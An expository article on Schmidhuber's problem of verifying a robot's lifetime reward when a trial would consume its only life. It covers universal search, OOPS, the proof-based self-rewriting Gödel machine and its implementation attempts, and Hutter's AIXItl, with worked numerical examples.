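# Verifying the lifetime utility of a robot's behaviour when testing it would use up the robot's life

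## Why trying a behaviour out can use up the robot's life

The lifetime utility of a robot's behaviour is the total reward the robot can expect to collect if it follows that behaviour until it stops working. Measuring this directly would mean letting the robot follow the behaviour and adding up the rewards until it stopped working, which would use up the life of a robot that has only one. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, raised this difficulty in 2003 while explaining why a self-improving machine might need mathematical proofs about its own future.

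The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Time runs in discrete steps. The robot receives inputs from its environment and sends back outputs, such as motor commands. Some of the inputs are rewards, which can be negative, as when the robot bumps into an obstacle. A behaviour, or policy, is a rule or program that determines what the robot does given everything it has observed so far. The lifetime, T, is the number of steps for which the robot will act. The environment is reactive, meaning that its later responses depend on the robot's earlier actions. It may also be stochastic, or partly random, so the same behaviour can lead to quite different total rewards.

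Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, writes the utility at any moment of the life as

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the robot's own hardware, including its memory, Env is the state of the environment, "time" is the current step and r(τ) is the reward at step τ. The symbol E_μ is the probability-weighted average over everything that could still happen from the present state. The probabilities μ describe how the environment reacts, and the robot may not know them. It has a set M of candidates for μ, which encodes its prior knowledge of the world. The behaviour has no separate symbol because the robot's program is part of s, so comparing two behaviours means comparing u for two states that hold different programs. Past rewards are left out of u because no choice can alter them. Future rewards are not discounted, so a reward in the last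 hour counts as much as one in the first.

T need not be a fixed number. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that burns at least a litre of gasoline per hour and has to find hidden, limited depots to refuel. It dies when its tank is empty, when it falls off a cliff, or after 100 years at the latest, and its reward is proportional to its lifespan. The utility of a behaviour is therefore roughly the robot's expected lifespan under that behaviour, and an observer has to wait for the robot to die to measure its actual lifespan.

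Schmidhuber's 2005 chapter with the same main title, *Gödel Machines*, ends the formula's sum at the expected lifetime instead of the actual one. The two versions can give different values. Suppose that a robot lives either 2 steps or 10, with equal chances, and earns 1 at every step after the sixth. Its expected lifetime is 6, so the sum up to that step is 0, while the expected sum up to the actual end is half of 4, or 2. The 2006 revision of the original report uses the actual lifetime T, which is the better definition. Schmidhuber also allows other goals, such as worst-case reward instead of average reward, or reward per unit of time.

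### Problems with a quick check

Much of computer science deals with problems whose proposed solutions are easy to test. Finding the prime factors of a large integer may take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying the factors. Schmidhuber's report *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, first circulated in 2002, defines a problem as a procedure that tests any proposed solution, returning 1 if it is a solution and 0 if it is not.

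Universal search, a general method for problems of this kind, goes back to a two-page paper by Leonid Levin from 1973. It starts with a small time budget and a probability for every program that the computer could run, for instance a higher one for shorter programs. In each round, the method gives every program a fraction of the budget equal to the program's probability, and it tries all programs that can finish within their share. If none of them solves the problem, it doubles the budget and starts another round. Each program's share must cover the time needed to create the program, run it and test its result.

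For example, a program with probability 1/1024 that needs 5,000 steps in all gets only 4,096 steps from a budget of 2²², which is too few. The next round doubles its share to 8,192, enough for it to finish. All rounds together take at most about 16.8 million steps, some 3,400 times what the program needs by itself. This factor may be huge, but it depends on the program's probability and not on the size of the problem, so in the usual notation of complexity theory the search is as fast as the best program. Schmidhuber points out that the method automatically penalises any result that is hard to test.

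His own Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, extends universal search to a sequence of tasks. It stores each program that solves a task so that later tasks can use it. It then spends half of its search time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one, and the other half on programs started from scratch. In his experiments, OOPS first took about a third of a day on a personal computer to find a program that produces k ones followed by k twos, for every k up to 30. Within two to three more days it found a general program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks, the shortest solution has more than a billion moves.

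Checking a solution took little computation in both cases. For the strings, the computation grew with their length, which was at most about 60 symbols. For the puzzle, the test was whether the first two pegs were empty. Making the billion moves took computing time, but the puzzle did not wear out while OOPS tried thousands of bad programs on it.

### When the check is the life itself

Lifelong reward has no such check in general. In the November 2003 version of *The New AI*, a survey of his group's work, Schmidhuber (2003) remarked that the total utility of a robot's behaviour may be hard to verify because the evaluation may take up the robot's entire lifetime. He argues this at greater length in the 2005 chapter, where he writes that the naive test of a program would last for the learner's whole life, so one could test only a single program and "afterwards life would be over". He kept the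 argument in the 2006 revision of *Gödel Machines*, where he uses it to explain why neither universal search nor OOPS applies directly to lifelong reward.

Under his definitions, the guarantee for OOPS still holds but covers no program when a test takes the robot's whole remaining life. A searcher is n-bias-optimal if it is sure to find any solution that takes no more total time, testing included, than the solution's probability times the available search time, divided by n. For OOPS, n is about 8. If the test and the available search time both equal the remaining life, a program would need a probability of at least 8, which is impossible. Even a perfect searcher, with n equal to 1, would need a program that had probability 1 from the start, which would leave nothing to search for.

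Universal search does no better, because with a robot life of 10,000 hours, it would fully test a behaviour of probability 1/1024 only after its budget had passed 10 million hours, or roughly 1,170 years.

The 2003 wording, with its "may", is the more accurate of the two, because some lifetime rewards can be determined early. *Gödel Machines* gives the example of a machine whose whole reward is 1/t, where t is the time it takes to produce and verify a proof or disproof of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). Once the proof or disproof is verified, the machine's lifetime total is known, however much longer it runs. The total is harder to determine early when much of the reward depends on how the world will respond to actions the robot has not yet taken.

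Schmidhuber nevertheless outlined a way to use OOPS for lifelong reward. One copy of OOPS searches for a program that predicts the robot's future inputs, including rewards, from the record so far. A second copy searches for actions that earn a high predicted reward up to some time limit. The robot carries out one action and the cycle repeats. This restores the quick check, because the second search tests its candidates against the predictor instead of in the robot's life. But the check now measures predicted reward, which is only as good as the predictor. In the OOPS report, he left open whether any variant of this scheme uses its computing time in a near-optimal way. The Gödel machine, which he proposed the following year, replaces the test with a proof about its outcome wherever it can find one.

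### Four obstacles

The remark that life would be over covers several different difficulties, and a remedy for one can leave the others where they were.

One reason is that a full trial can take as long as the robot's life. The sum in the utility formula runs to T with no discount, so a shorter trial leaves out terms that count in full. If the trial depends on a slow physical process, such as a joint that takes a year to wear out, a faster computer inside the robot does not shorten it.

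The robot also cannot go back and give a rival behaviour the same start. Suppose the gasoline robot tries one behaviour for a month and drains two depots. Whatever it tries in the second month starts with less gasoline available, which puts the second behaviour at a disadvantage. (The second behaviour could instead have an advantage, if the first discovered a large depot.) A fair comparison needs a reset, which returns the robot and its world to an earlier state. OOPS relies on resets to restore the memory that each failed candidate changed. Schmidhuber says that the method loses its theoretical foundation and becomes a heuristic where resets are impossible. He notes that it can plan the movements of a simulated robot arm, but that a precise reset may not be guaranteed with a physical robot. Some trials, such as the one in which the robot falls off the cliff, make any reset impossible.

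Chance is a separate obstacle. Lifetime utility is an expectation, an average over all the lives the robot might have from here, and a completed life provides only one sample. In a deterministic world, the total from one life would equal the expectation, but the test would still take the robot's whole life and leave no time to try the rival behaviour.

Finally, the robot can't use the result, because the sum is complete only at step T, when no steps remain in which to act differently. This holds even in a deterministic world with just two behaviours to choose between, since by the time the robot knows the exact value of one, it has no time left to try the other. Another robot might be able to use the value if its circumstances are similar enough, though the value was measured over a different robot's life.

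### A robot with 10,000 hours

In an invented example, a robot has 10,000 hours to live and ten candidate behaviours. Trying each one for a whole lifetime would take 100,000 hours, so the robot tries each for 500 hours and then keeps the best. The trials take 5,000 hours, half its life. The robot still collects rewards during the trials, but if the best behaviour earns 0.9 per hour and the ten average 0.5, it collects 2,500 instead of the 4,500 it would have earned by using the best behaviour for those hours.

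These trials show the robot only the first 5% of what each behaviour would do over a full life. Suppose behaviour A earns 1 per hour but ruins a gearbox after 2,000 hours of use, which stops the robot for good. Behaviour B earns 0.9 per hour and does no damage. After 500 hours each, A leads by 500 to 450, so the robot picks A for the rest of its life and collects another 1,500 before the gearbox fails. B would have earned 4,500 over the rest of the robot's life. Over a full life, A would earn 2,000 and B 9,000. The trial therefore favoured the much worse behaviour, even though every measurement in it was accurate.

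Longer trials would reveal the gearbox problem, but at 2,000 hours each, the robot could try only five behaviours and would have no life left to use the best one. Shorter trials save time but reveal even less. The order of the trials also matters. The tenth behaviour starts at hour 4,500, after nine others have worn the robot down, so a low score may reflect that wear more than the behaviour itself.

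Even a full-length trial can mislead when outcomes are random. Suppose one behaviour always yields a total of 9,000, while another yields 9,900 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, perhaps because it uses a shortcut over thin ice. The second behaviour has a mean of 0.9 × 9,900 = 8,910, which is 90 less than the first. But it yields the higher total in nine lives out of ten, so an observer who saw one life of each would usually choose the wrong behaviour.

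A few more lives would not settle which behaviour is better. The average of ten lives on the ice exceeds 9,000 only if all ten go well, which happens about 35% of the time. With twenty lives, the average exceeds 9,000 if at most one fails, which happens about 39% of the time, so doubling the number of lives makes the wrong conclusion slightly more likely. The risky behaviour's totals have a standard deviation of 2,970, so it takes 1,089 lives to reduce the standard error of the average to 90, the difference the observer is trying to detect.

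A robot with one life could coherently ignore averages and prefer the behaviour that wins nine times out of ten. That preference amounts to a different utility function, one that rewards the chance of passing 9,000, and Schmidhuber's framework allows other goals that can be stated formally. But a single trial still couldn't justify the choice, because the robot would need to know that the probability is 0.9 and not, say, 0.4, and one successful life is compatible with both. If the goal were the best worst case, the safe behaviour would be the right choice, but trying the risky one would give no sign that the ice can break in nine lives out of ten.

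### Two boxes

Schmidhuber's own example, which involves no chance, appears in both the OOPS report and *The New AI*, where he uses it to distinguish search from reinforcement learning. In each trial, an agent may open one of two boxes and keep the contents. In trial n the left box holds 100n Swiss francs and the right box holds 2ⁿ, but the agent does not know this in advance. The left box holds more for the first nine trials, from 100 francs against 2 in the first to 900 against 512 in the ninth. In the tenth the right box holds more, 1,024 francs against 1,000, and its lead then grows rapidly.

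Suppose the agent's life lasts 20 trials. A good searcher that looks at the first nine will settle on "open the left box", which is the better choice in every one of them. Those nine trials cover 45% of the life and contain no noise. Opening the left box in all 20 trials brings 21,000 francs, but switching to the right box at trial 10 brings about 2.1 million, a hundred times as much.

Schmidhuber thinks a good reinforcement learner should find the regularity behind the rewards and pick the right box in trial 10 without having seen that trial. To do so, it needs some evidence about the right box, which costs money. If it opens that box in the first three trials, it gives up 586 francs and learns the sequence 2, 4, 8. Both 2ⁿ and n² − n + 2 fit these numbers, but the second formula continues with 14 instead of 16, and under it the left box remains the better choice through trial 100. Opening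 the right box a fourth time would tell these two formulas apart, but there are always others that agree on four values and diverge later. The agent can predict trial 10 only if it assumes something about which rules the world might follow, and in the utility formula the set M encodes that assumption.

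## Proof by the machine itself: the Gödel machine

A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will bring more reward over the rest of its life than keeping the current code. The robot therefore derives the result of a trial, or enough of it to rank the two options, from premises about its hardware and its world, without first trying the new behaviour. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. The machine's proofs are similarly about the program that produces them.

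### An acting program and a proof searcher

The initial software, which Schmidhuber calls p, has two parts. One part, e, controls the robot and can be any existing method, such as an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, with no proof that it is a good one. The other part is a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites of p together with proofs that they are worthwhile. The two parts share the processor, and the utility function accounts for the computing time they use, since a robot that spends too long looking for a better way to refuel can run out of gasoline.

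The searcher writes to a few reserved areas of memory. One area, switchprog, holds a candidate program that would change p. Another, proof, holds a growing list of theorems. A single bit, switchbit, starts at 0. Once the machine sets it to 1, switchprog takes control and can overwrite everything except the clock and a few other hardware variables. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) kept this layout and added recurrent neural networks, whose units feed back into one another, to the kinds of hardware that could run it.

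A rewrite might change only how much computing time the searcher gets, or it might make e carry out experiments, which can be worthwhile in expectation even if the results later suggest carrying on as before. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years that spends ten of them building faster hardware. If it received no reward in that decade, it would have to prove that its rate of reward would then rise by more than a ninth, because the remaining 90 years would have to yield more reward than 100 years without the new hardware. The machine can also replace its utility function, but only if the replacement scores higher under the old one.

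### What the machine takes as given

A formal proof is a list of statements. Each statement either is an axiom, which is a premise accepted without proof, or follows from earlier statements by a rule of logic. The Gödel machine starts with six kinds of axiom.

Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory from one cycle to the next. For example, the number that marks the machine's place in its program goes up by one each cycle unless a certain bit signals a jump. Reward axioms give the costs of computing and of physical actions, and the value of particular inputs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two input bits are both 1. Utility axioms define the goal, such as the expected sum of rewards up to the end of the machine's life.

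The initial state axioms describe the contents of the memory at the first step. The memory holds p, and p includes the axioms, so the description has to contain itself. This is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own text. Together with the hardware axioms, the initial state axioms let the searcher derive statements about what any program on the machine will do, including the searcher itself.

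The uncertainty axioms are the standard axioms of arithmetic, probability theory and string manipulation. They make it possible to prove theorems about chance, for instance that after a certain memory state and input, another input will appear within the next 15,597 cycles with a probability above 99.8%. Schmidhuber's main design assumes that the hardware never makes random errors. He suggests that a more realistic version would treat the hardware as partly random too, so its theorems would hold only with some probability.

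Environment axioms restrict how the world can respond to the robot by defining the set M of probability distributions that might describe the world. M might contain every distribution a computer could calculate, or the axioms might describe a completely predictable world. Two intermediate options are a world whose state the robot can always identify from its current input, and the Speed Prior, which gives low probability to worlds that take long to compute.

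The two boxes from the previous section show how what the agent can prove depends on these axioms. Suppose the agent has reached trial 10 of 20, and the axioms allow two payout rules for the right box, 2ⁿ francs or n² − n + 2 francs in trial n. Opening the left box in the remaining 11 trials brings 16,500 francs. Opening the right box each time brings about 2.1 million under the doubling rule and only 2,442 under the other. If the axioms state only that one of the two rules holds, the agent can't prove that either box is better, because a proof would have to hold under both rules. If they also give the doubling rule a probability above about 0.7%, the agent can prove that always opening the right box has a higher expected value than always opening the left.

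Schmidhuber argues that formal proof can work in an uncertain world if one simply adds the axioms of probability, and notes that people already publish many proofs about learning methods in random environments. These show that proofs about chance are possible, but the designer of a particular robot still has to know which environment axioms are true of its surroundings. A proof from false axioms may lead the robot to make a harmful rewrite.

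### Turning observations into theorems

Axioms written before the robot's life began cannot include what it has seen since. The machine therefore has an instruction called state2theorem, which reads part of the memory and adds a theorem stating what that part contained at a certain time. The memory also holds inputs from the world, so the robot can use its experience as a premise in its proofs.

The gasoline robot might use this to record that its camera detected a full depot. The theorem covers only the camera's signal. To conclude that there is fuel at that place and that it will still be there tomorrow, the robot also needs environment axioms that link such signals to depots and limit how quickly depots can empty.

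The same instruction can record the result of a computation. Schmidhuber notes that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it produces. Once the result is in memory, the machine doesn't have to prove it.

The machine's memory may change while the instruction is reading it. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine calls the instruction at cycle 7,770,000 but obtains a theorem about cycle 7,775,555, because the initial check and the reading of the clock take 5,555 cycles. Some parts of the memory change because the machine is reading them, such as the counter that tracks the reading. The instruction first tests for this and adds no theorem if the reading would be unreliable.

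Only five other instructions affect the search's results. They add an axiom, apply a rule of logic to two earlier theorems, delete a theorem to save space, store a candidate in switchprog, and check whether the search has reached its goal. A program made from these instructions can waste time but cannot add an invalid step to the proof.

### The target theorem

The searcher's goal is to prove a statement of the following form:

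u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁) ]

Here t₁ is a time, s(t₁) is the machine's state at that time and Env(t₁) is the state of its environment. The symbol ⊕ means the same state with one bit set to the value in the brackets. The left side is the utility of handing control to switchprog at t₁, and the right side is the utility of leaving the bit at 0.

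If the bit stays at 0, p keeps running, including its proof searcher. The right side therefore includes the rewards from all the rewrites the searcher would make later, not just the rewards the robot would earn if it never changed. A rewrite satisfies the inequality only if making it now has higher utility than waiting for a better one.

The theorem applies only to t₁ because the value of a rewrite depends on how much life remains. A slow rewrite may be worthwhile at cycle 5,000 but useless at cycle 9,000. When the last line of the proof has the right form, the check instruction tests whether there is still time to set the bit before t₁. If there isn't, the machine leaves the bit unchanged and keeps searching. Otherwise it sets the bit, waits until the clock has passed t₁ and starts switchprog. As Schmidhuber noted in *The New AI*, checking the proof and handing over control also take up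 part of the robot's life, so the machine must allow for them.

### A robot with a lever

Schmidhuber sketches a case in which a target theorem has a short proof. The machine starts out running AIXItl, a general method by Marcus Hutter that needs a very long set-up phase before it acts. Repeatedly pressing a lever earns the highest reward, so the machine can easily prove that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing. Schmidhuber gives no numbers, but a simpler invented robot shows how the proof might run.

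This robot earns 1 per lever press, and p presses the lever once every 4 cycles while the searcher works. The searcher has found a rewrite that takes 1,000 idle cycles, after which the robot presses once every 2 cycles. Under the axioms, no program can press faster and no rewrite takes fewer idle cycles. L is the number of cycles left at t₁. The table leaves out the few cycles needed for checking and rounds fractions of a press.

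| Step in the proof | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Each press adds 1 to the total, and nothing else changes it | Environment and reward axioms |
| p presses once every 4 cycles until a switch | Initial state axioms (the text of p) and hardware axioms |
| The new program idles for 1,000 cycles, then presses once every 2 | The text of switchprog, which state2theorem reads from memory, and hardware axioms |
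| No program presses more than once every 2 cycles, and every rewrite costs at least 1,000 idle cycles | Environment axioms (the lever's speed) and hardware axioms |
| L cycles remain at t₁ | An environment axiom that gives the length of the life |
| Switching at t₁ earns (L − 1,000)/2, and never switching earns L/4 | Arithmetic, from the steps above |
| Waiting d cycles and then switching earns at most d/4 + (L − d − 1,000)/2, which is d/4 less than switching at t₁ | The two limits on speed and cost, and arithmetic |
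| Switching at t₁ has the higher utility if L exceeds 2,000 | Utility axioms, which define utility as the sum of rewards to the end of the life |

With 10,000 cycles left, the robot earns 4,500 presses if it switches programs and 2,500 if it never does. Taking 400 cycles to find the proof would reduce the higher total by 100. If the search takes more than 8,000 cycles, fewer than 2,000 remain, and the robot would earn more by keeping its old program. The new program does not need a proof searcher, since the axioms rule out any further improvement. Schmidhuber accepts this consequence and remarks that in some uninteresting environments the best thing a machine can do is become dumb.

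The proof was short mainly because the axioms limit how good any later rewrite could be. Without that limit, the machine would have to reason about what its own searcher would find. Suppose another program could press the lever in every cycle after the same 1,000 idle cycles, and the searcher would find it after d more cycles. With 10,000 cycles left, waiting for it would earn d/4 + (9,000 − d), or 9,000 − 3d/4. The slower program would earn 4,500 if it ended the search, so waiting is better if d is less than 6,000.

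To switch to the slower program, the machine would have to prove that the searcher will find nothing as good as the faster program in that time. This could be much harder than proving that the slower program improves on p. A rewrite that keeps the searcher gives up less, because the machine could still find the faster program after another 1,000 idle cycles. Schmidhuber expects that in many cases a Gödel machine would keep searching for proofs and only speed up parts of the searcher.

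Waiting can also be better when the robot's lifespan is uncertain. Suppose the original lever robot has a 90% chance of stopping after 100 cycles and otherwise lives for 100,000. On average, it earns about 2,520 if it never switches and 4,950 if it switches at once. But it earns 4,970 if it presses at its old speed for 100 cycles and switches only if it is still working. If the searcher would make that later switch, the target theorem is false at the start of the robot's life, even though switching at once earns nearly twice as much as never switching.

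### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber proves that whenever a Gödel machine changes itself after proving a target theorem, starting switchprog at that moment has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This global optimality theorem holds for any utility function that the machine can state formally, provided the axioms are consistent.

The proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem already contains most of the conclusion. At t₁ the machine can either run switchprog or continue to search. Continuing includes every alternative that the search would later produce, along with any utility lost by waiting for it. If one of those alternatives made waiting the better choice, the target theorem would be false and the machine could not have proved it.

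Consistency alone doesn't quite support the last step, because consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose the lever robot's axioms are consistent, and under them the rewrite takes 1,000 idle cycles, but it really takes 6,000. With 10,000 cycles left, the robot proves that switching will earn 4,500 instead of 2,500. It switches and earns only 2,000. The theorem guarantees a better choice in the real world only if the axioms are true there.

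"Globally optimal" also has a narrow meaning here. The chosen rewrite only has to beat what the present searcher would achieve in the remaining life. It needn't be the best program that exists, or even the best that the machine could prove to be an improvement. If the searcher is very slow, waiting has little value, so even a modest rewrite can be optimal. Schmidhuber says explicitly that the theorem is relative to the proof searcher the designer installs at the start.

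The theorem addresses the worry that a good first rewrite might lead to a bad second one. The utility of switching takes into account everything the new program will do until the end of its life, including its own rewrites. A proof about the first change therefore covers the effects of later ones, and the machine needs no separate proof at each level of self-improvement. Whether a machine can prove enough about the proofs its successor will rely on is a separate and difficult question.

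Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version, which replaces > in the target theorem with ≥. The machine then changes itself once it has proved that the change will not lower its expected reward, and the optimality theorem becomes correspondingly weaker. The lever robot with exactly 2,000 cycles left would earn 500 whether or not it switched, so it could switch under the relaxed rule but not under the strict one.

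He illustrates the relaxed version with an agent that has an empty fridge at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route or plan the next day, but it may be able to prove that it should leave now and decide the rest later. He thinks a limited rewrite like this will often be easier to justify than a complete one, because most of the agent's future behaviour can stay the same.

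### Why a proof can take less time than a trial

The machine can check a proof quickly even if the proof is about a very long life. Each line is an axiom, a recorded observation or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. The instructions allow only valid steps, so the machine only has to test whether the last line is a target theorem and whether enough time remains.

A proof doesn't have to get longer as the robot's life does. The statement that p presses the lever once every 4 cycles until the end takes one line, whether the end is 10,000 cycles away or a billion, while a trial has to run through every cycle. Schmidhuber describes the machine as replacing slow tests, where it can, with "much faster proofs of predictable test outcomes". The outcomes must be predictable because a proof exists only if the axioms determine enough of the outcome.

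The machine also saves work because the target theorem only compares two utilities. It may be possible to prove which is higher without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. If making the change takes a negligible part of the lifetime, it may be easy to prove the change worthwhile without knowing how much reward the machine will eventually collect.

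The lever robot can also prove that it should switch without knowing the reward per press or the exact value of L. If each press earns an unknown positive amount r, r cancels from both sides of the comparison, and the condition is still that L exceeds 2,000. For L, the robot needs only axioms stating that at least 5,000 cycles remain and that its choices do not affect the length of its life. It still cannot tell whether its lifetime reward will be in the thousands or the millions.

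This helps a great deal when a robot has only one life, because a proof can rank two behaviours before the robot has tried either, without calculating a value for each. But the proof is only possible if the difference between the behaviours follows from the axioms. If the better choice depends on whether the ice will break, and the axioms contain nothing about ice, the robot can't prove which choice is better.

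### Searching for the proof

Checking a proof may be quick, but finding it can take a very long time. The simplest method generates every possible proof in order of length, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's machine instead searches for proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A short program with a loop might write a proof with thousands of similar steps, and the search may find that program much sooner than a direct search would find the proof.

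Universal search can look for proof techniques because the machine can quickly check whether a technique produces a target theorem. Each technique w has an initial probability P(w). In a language with K instructions, for example, P(w) might be K to the power −l, where l is the number of instructions in w. In round i, the search runs each technique for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps, then clears the technique's temporary storage.

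Unlike in the usual form of universal search, proof techniques here can read the robot's inputs, so the same technique may produce a different proof, or none, when it runs again later. Schmidhuber's guarantee therefore applies to a technique that works quickly regardless of when it starts. If such a technique needs at most f(k) steps for a problem of difficulty k, the search needs at most a constant times f(k)/P(w) steps. This is O(f(k)), because 1/P(w) does not depend on k.

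That notation does not show how large 1/P(w) can be. Suppose the language has 64 instructions and a useful technique consists of five of them, so its probability is about one in a billion. If the technique takes 1,000 steps to run, the search finishes running it by round 40, after at most about 2.2 trillion steps, not counting the time for clearing storage. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would take about 37 minutes to perform that many.

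If the technique consists of ten instructions instead of five, the same calculation gives an upper bound on the search time of about 2.4 × 10²¹ steps, or 75,000 years, up from less than an hour. That is about 750 times the life of a robot that lasts a century. The search might finish sooner, but a robot with one life can't rely on that.

Schmidhuber criticises earlier optimal methods for this kind of hidden constant, which he says is typically far larger than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He argues that the Gödel machine can escape it by proving that a faster searcher would be worthwhile and then installing one. The machine can also reuse proof techniques that have already worked, as OOPS reuses successful programs. But the original searcher has to find the first proof at its original speed. If that takes longer than the robot's life, the machine never improves its searcher.

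The designers could reduce the problem by proving useful theorems in advance and adding them to the axioms, which would use none of the robot's lifetime. For Schmidhuber, the remaining practical question is which generally useful theorems to add. This is hard to answer because the searcher must be able to complete its first proof early enough for the rewrite to be worthwhile.

Some object that automated theorem proving is very hard. Schmidhuber replies that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, already depend heavily on computers, and that humans and Gödel machines face the same fundamental limits. That may be so, but humans can spend decades on a proof before anyone builds the robot. The Gödel machine has to search during its own limited life, so a proof that is possible in principle may still come too late.

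### Attempts to build one

Three years after the first report, Schmidhuber's survey *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* acknowledged that the Gödel machine had no practical implementations. It added that these would probably require a thoughtful choice of the initial axioms and proof searcher.

By 2011 Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group at IDSIA, had built a virtual machine, a simulated computer on which they could run a first implementation of the Gödel machine. They also considered how different ways of searching for proofs would lead to a family of Gödel machines. *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang and Goertzel, 2012) includes a chapter by the two researchers on progress towards an implementation.

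*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an interview, gives a fuller account of the state of the work. Steunebrink was then also collaborating on the project with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the safety of advanced AI. He divided the design into a solver that does the useful work, a searcher that looks for rewrites, and a scheduler that allocates time between them. The searcher can modify all three.

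He had written a system called Sleight to run such programs. It translates code from the programming language Scheme and runs it on a virtual machine that lets each process inspect and change itself or any other process while running. It divides the work into very small blocks and can interrupt it between any two, which gave a program about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect itself on an average desktop computer. A process could easily disable itself, but according to Steunebrink it could not crash the virtual machine.

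Steunebrink considered one part of the problem solved, namely how to give a Gödel machine access to its own code and memory. The machine needs this access to read its state and carry out rewrites, but the access does not give it a way to prove that a rewrite is worthwhile.

Steunebrink was still working on how to formally describe, inside a program on the system, what the system's instructions do. In Schmidhuber's design, the hardware axioms provide this description, and without it the searcher cannot prove what a new program would do. Steunebrink said that the rules were extremely simple but that theoretical obstacles might remain, including the consequences of Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about its own proofs.

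He also wondered how well existing theorem provers would work in a Gödel machine, because they commonly assume that the data they reason about stay the same while they run. In a Gödel machine, those data include the running prover itself, which changes with each step and has limited time and memory. Steunebrink did not report that the system had proved any target theorem or rewritten itself on the basis of such a proof.

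He was also not confident that one could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for it to improve itself. He thought people might have to raise AI systems more the way parents raise children, with a lot of interaction, occasional tests and corrections. He was therefore also working on AERA, a separate system designed to grow from a small initial program.

Nobody appears to have completed a full Gödel machine since then, so nobody has measured how much of a robot's life the search for a first useful proof would take.

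## Programs that prove a lower bound on their own future reward

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after comparing the future with the new program to the future in which the search goes on. A robot could also choose a program on weaker evidence. If it can prove that one program will earn at least 5,000 on average, and can't prove a lower bound above 2,000 for any other, it has a reason to run the first program, even if it doesn't know any program's exact lifetime utility.

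Marcus Hutter, then also at IDSIA, designed the agent AIXItl around this idea three years before the Gödel machine. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) outlines the agent, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the full construction. In the name, t and l stand for limits on the running time and length of the programs the agent considers.

### The ideal behind it

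AIXItl is a cut-down version of AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every world a computer program could generate. AIXI gives each world-program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, and Hutter calls the weighted mixture of worlds ξ. AIXI discards the programs that do not fit its actions and observations so far, then picks the action with the highest weighted sum of future rewards, assuming it will keep choosing the same way. No computer can run AIXI, because some world-programs run forever without producing the next input, and no general method can identify all of them.

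Limiting the length and running time of the world-programs lets the agent compute the mixture, but the agent still has to consider every sequence of actions and inputs up to its horizon. With two possible actions and two possible inputs per cycle, a horizon of 100 cycles gives 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, sequences. Hutter dismissed this version as useless in practice. In chess, for example, it would outplay only programs that search by brute force, which play very poorly at any reasonable speed. He therefore put the limits on the agent's candidate programs instead, and looked for a way to rank them without working through every possible future.

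### Valid approximations

In each cycle k, a candidate program p outputs an action and a number w_k, which is its rating of its own future reward. A program could win every comparison by outputting a huge number. AIXItl therefore admits only programs with a proof that their ratings are never too high. Hutter calls such a program a valid approximation, and defines the property, VA(p), as

w_k(h) ≤ V(p, h) for every cycle k and every possible history h,

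where V(p, h) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · (r_k + … + r_T)

The history h contains all actions and inputs before cycle k. The sum runs over the world-programs q that fit h, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The rewards r_k to r_T are what the robot would receive in world q if p controlled it from cycle k until the end of its life. The condition covers every possible history, so one excessive rating disqualifies a program, even if it occurs in a situation that never arises.

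A lower bound on V(p, h) is easier to obtain than its exact value. A computer can run the world-programs side by side for increasingly long times. Whenever one of them reproduces the history and continues to the end of the life, the computer adds that program's weighted reward to a running total. If rewards are never negative, the total can only rise, so it is a valid rating whenever the computer stops. Given enough time, it gets arbitrarily close to V(p, h). Upper bounds do not converge this way, because a world-program that has produced nothing so far might still add to the sum.

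The method needs non-negative rewards because AIXItl treats a rating of 0 as always a valid lower bound. A robot that loses points when it bumps into an obstacle would need a reward scale without negative values.

The ratings are also not in ordinary units of reward, because Hutter does not divide the sum by the total weight of the worlds that fit the history. This does not affect the ranking, since the total is the same for every program. But if those worlds have a total weight of one in a million, a program that can expect to earn 9,000 cannot have a valid rating above 0.009. The rating is still a lower bound on the expected reward, but a very loose one.

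A program can contain its own proof checker, look for a bound that holds for the current history, and output 0 if it finds none. The proof of VA(p) then only has to show that this internal check works, with no separate argument for every situation the program might meet. Much of the reasoning then happens during the robot's life, and the program has to finish it within the time limit for each cycle.

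### What the set-up and each action cost

AIXItl first generates every string of l_P bits, where l_P is the maximum length of a proof, and checks whether each string is a proof of VA(p) for some program p. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than l bits. The robot then starts to act. In each cycle, AIXItl runs every remaining program on the real history for up to t computing steps. A program that doesn't finish gets a rating of 0. AIXItl carries out the action of the program with the highest rating and reads the next input.

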